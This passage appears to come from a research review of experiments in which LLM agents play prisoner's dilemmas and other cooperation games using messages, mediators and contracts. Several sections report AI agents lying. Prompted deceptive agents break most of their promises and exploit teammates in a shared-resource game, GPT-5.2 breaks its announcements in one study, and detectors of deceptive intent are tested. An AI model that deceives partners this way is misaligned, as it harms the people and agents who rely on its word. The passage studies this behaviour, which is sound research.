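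According to Anwar and Georgalos, participants almost always kept their promises but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures combine people with the AI, which made most of the threats and conditional promises. The reported percentages imply that, with chat before every round, the AI made about 545 of the 559 threats and 510 of the 520 promises to cooperate if the partner did. The result therefore mainly describes GPT-5.2, which kept its conditional promises but punished less often than it had threatened to. The same model broke almost all its announcements in the diner's dilemma of Shi and colleagues, so its honesty in one game does little to predict its honesty in another.

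People were less reliable than the AI, though how often they kept their own promises to it is unclear. Cooperation broke down in 27% of games with a single chat and 32% of games with repeated chat, and the person defected first in 82% and 95% of those breakdowns, respectively.

### Honest and deceptive agents

In games between AI agents, researchers can make one side dishonest and see whether the other adapts. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* describes repeated prisoner's dilemmas between copies of a small Google model, Gemma-3-12B. Each copy's prompt made it neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and its partner didn't know which. The software reversed an agent's chosen action 10% of the time, so a partner could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Each agent wrote its message after choosing its action, and its partner read the message before the next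 round. The messages therefore served both to explain the last move and to make promises about the next.

Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, and neutral agents broke 1% of theirs. Deceptive agents, whose instructions encouraged them to break promises, broke 84%. A yes-or-no message could convey at most one bit of information about the sender's next action. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents conveyed about half a bit, and those from deceptive agents 0.02 bits.

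Honest agents used the messages to recover from accidents. Without messages, two neutral agents who fell into mutual defection often stayed there, and an agent returned to cooperation only 9% of the time, compared with 22% with messages. Deceptive agents used the messages to reassure partners before exploiting them.

The researchers trained a program to tell deliberate betrayals from accidental ones by the words in the agents' private reasoning, and it did no better than chance. By contrast, the agents of Shi and colleagues usually planned their lies openly. A second program, which examined the model's internal activity instead, separated the two kinds of betrayal perfectly. But it read that activity at the point where the model states its action, so it may have detected only whether the next word would be "cooperate" or "defect", rather than deceptive intent. Only 25 of the 1,261 betrayals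 were accidental, so both tests had few examples of that kind.

### Which types survive

The researchers then simulated a population in which each type grows or shrinks depending on how its payoff compares with the average. Players earn 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The table shows the average payoff per round for each row's type in the actual games, apparently those with messages.

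| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earn less than either honest type against every opponent, so they die out. In simulations based on resampled games, they formed a stable population 26% of the time without messages, while benevolent agents did so 70% of the time with messages. Benevolent agents have only a tiny advantage over neutral ones, and their success doesn't benefit the population, since two benevolent agents earn 1.90 each and two neutral agents earn 2.33 each.

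In the cheap-talk models of Song and colleagues, by contrast, false signallers overrun conditional cooperators in well-mixed populations. The simulated population of AI agents is also well-mixed, so clustering can't explain why its liars fail. They probably fail because each pair played 30 rounds. A liar who is believed once gets 5 instead of 3, but the partner then stops cooperating, and deceptive agents averaged only 1.69 even against neutral ones. In the cheap-talk models, each encounter lasts one round, so a false signaller faces no retaliation.

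The simulation also has fewer ways for dishonesty to succeed, because none of its three fixed types can keep its word for 20 rounds and then cheat, or leave after a successful lie.

Retaliation is harder in a group. In a second game, four agents shared a supply of apples, and each either harvested or cleaned up pollution. Harvesting rewarded the individual, but at least two agents had to clean each round to keep the pollution from building up. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with messages, while its partners' payoffs fell from 2.14 to 1.38. It falsely promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more, and they couldn't stop cleaning to punish the liar without also losing the benefit themselves.

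Deceptive agents earned more than honest ones, both when one deceptive agent joined three honest agents and when one honest agent joined three deceptive agents. A population that copied its higher earners would therefore probably become more deceptive, though the researchers didn't simulate evolution in this game.

### Does it matter what the message contains?

A partner's past cooperation predicts its next move better if the partner doesn't keep switching actions. Lorè and colleagues measured how often four small open models changed their action from one round to the next. The models played ten-round games that ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one where cooperation is in each player's own interest. They switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time when each player sent a short message before every round.

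Much of the switching without messages was mechanical, with 92% of the agents based on Qwen 2.5 changing their action at every opportunity. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by between 26 and 30 percentage points, depending on the game, so they didn't just make these agents persist in defection. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation.

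To test whether a message's content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replaced the latest message in prompts from recorded games. The table shows how much each replacement reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
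| The agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Falcon, irrelevant text worked as well as a real message, so the presence of text alone seems to be enough. For Qwen, the content mattered, especially when the text appeared to come from the partner. But Qwen responded just as strongly to its own words when they were labeled as the partner's, so the effect doesn't require learning anything new about the partner.

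The latest message made almost no difference for Gemma and Granite, but Granite switched 73.5 points less often in games with messages than in games without them. Lorè and colleagues think this effect builds up through earlier messages and the play that follows them.

Another test varied both the partner's last action and the tone of its message. In three of the four models, whether a selfish message led to more switching than a cooperative one depended strongly on the partner's last action. These models therefore took behavior into account when responding to messages, as a sensible responder would, but the study doesn't show whether they believed the messages.

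### How mediators and contracts work

When messages aren't enough, agents may need an agreement that changes what they gain by defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of mechanisms that change this incentive. Repeated play and reputation leave each agent free to defect and rely on later consequences to deter it, while mediation and contracts let agents bind themselves before a single round.

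The procedure for mediation and contracts has four steps.

1. Every agent designs a mediator or a contract.
2. The agents vote for all the designs they approve of. The design with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Under mediation, each agent decides whether to hand its move to the mediator. Under a contract, each decides whether to sign, and the contract takes effect only if everyone does.
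4. The agents play. The mediator moves for those who delegated, and the software makes any payments that an active contract requires.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 point added to each player's payoff. A good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. An agent then has the following payoffs.

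| | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner also delegates, so an agent does not need to trust its partner to accept. If promises were not enforced, the trust threshold c/b would be one half here.

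A contract attaches a payment to each action. Suppose it requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each player gets 1. Cooperation therefore brings 2 points and defection 1, whatever the partner does. Any payment above c, or 1 point, makes cooperation the better choice.

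This payment resembles the compensation δ in the theory of paid proposals, but the arrangements differ. Agents in *CoopEval* pay nothing to propose or sign, so the arrangement cost ε is zero and nobody can profit by leaving the arrangement to others. They choose the size of the payment themselves, and a contract can also reward cooperation. If someone refuses to sign, the agents play the ordinary game, whereas in the five-strategy model they don't play at all. A fake committer could still sign a contract and defect, but she would have to make the payment. She couldn't defect after delegating to a mediator, because an agent that delegates no longer chooses its own action.

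To explain why everyone has to agree to a contract, Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's proof that players who can each commit to payments unilaterally will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues also leave free messages out of their comparison.

### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation

The study covered six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games.

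- In a public goods game, three players shared contributions multiplied by 1.5.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number, but the player who had named it gained 2 and the other lost 2.
- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. Everyone defecting counts as 0% and everyone cooperating as 100%.

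| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repeated play | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

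Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of the four families of mechanisms, so theory alone doesn't explain the differences. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four, even with contracts, because agents can refuse to sign.

In repeated play, games again had an 80% chance of continuing, so a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gained 1 point immediately but could expect to lose 4 if the partner retaliated permanently. Reputation put the same pressure on an agent through future partners, who saw its last three rounds. In the weaker of the two reputation versions, future partners also saw how the agent's earlier partners had behaved towards others, and this extra information apparently did more harm than good.

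Agents made poor use of reputations. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. In 58% of their explanations, they expressed concern about the partner's intentions. Trust was also a common consideration in repeated play, but it barely featured in agents' final decisions under mediation or contracts, as one would expect if a good agreement makes trust unnecessary.

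Proposals were often good enough to have this effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did, and in the public goods game 94% did. Because of the vote, one sound proposal could also serve the whole group. Mediation did worse on average, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate.

A binding agreement can still be a bad deal for someone who signs it. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's figure is very imprecise because the researchers ran each line-up only three times, but it illustrates a risk that the models of paid proposals leave out because they fix the terms in advance. When the terms can vary, a responder may need to judge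 them as well as the partner.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. Cooperation then rose to at least 99% of the possible gain under repeated play, mediation and contracts, but fell from 7% to 2% without a mechanism. The simulation only changes how common the six models are, so it can't produce a new agent that has learned to exploit the mechanism. This makes it a weaker test than the evolutionary models in which fake committers can always reappear.

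### Refusing an agreement and paying for one

Of these four studies, only *CoopEval* lets AI agents refuse a binding agreement. The agents seldom refused contracts. In most of the games, 70% to 90% of votes produced at least one proposal that every participant approved, and all players then signed the winning contract at an even higher rate.

Refusals to use a mediator were more common. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action such as delegating was best but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable", so some refusals did not reflect distrust or a plan to exploit the partner. A proposer who concluded from such a refusal that GPT-4o was a defector might therefore be wrong, although the same conclusion is safe in the five-strategy model.

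None of the four studies varies the arrangement cost, so they can't test its upper limit. The kind of test that would suit the Jena game would also work with the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, where the limit is two thirds of a point. One agent could offer a contract for half a point in some games and for a full point in others.
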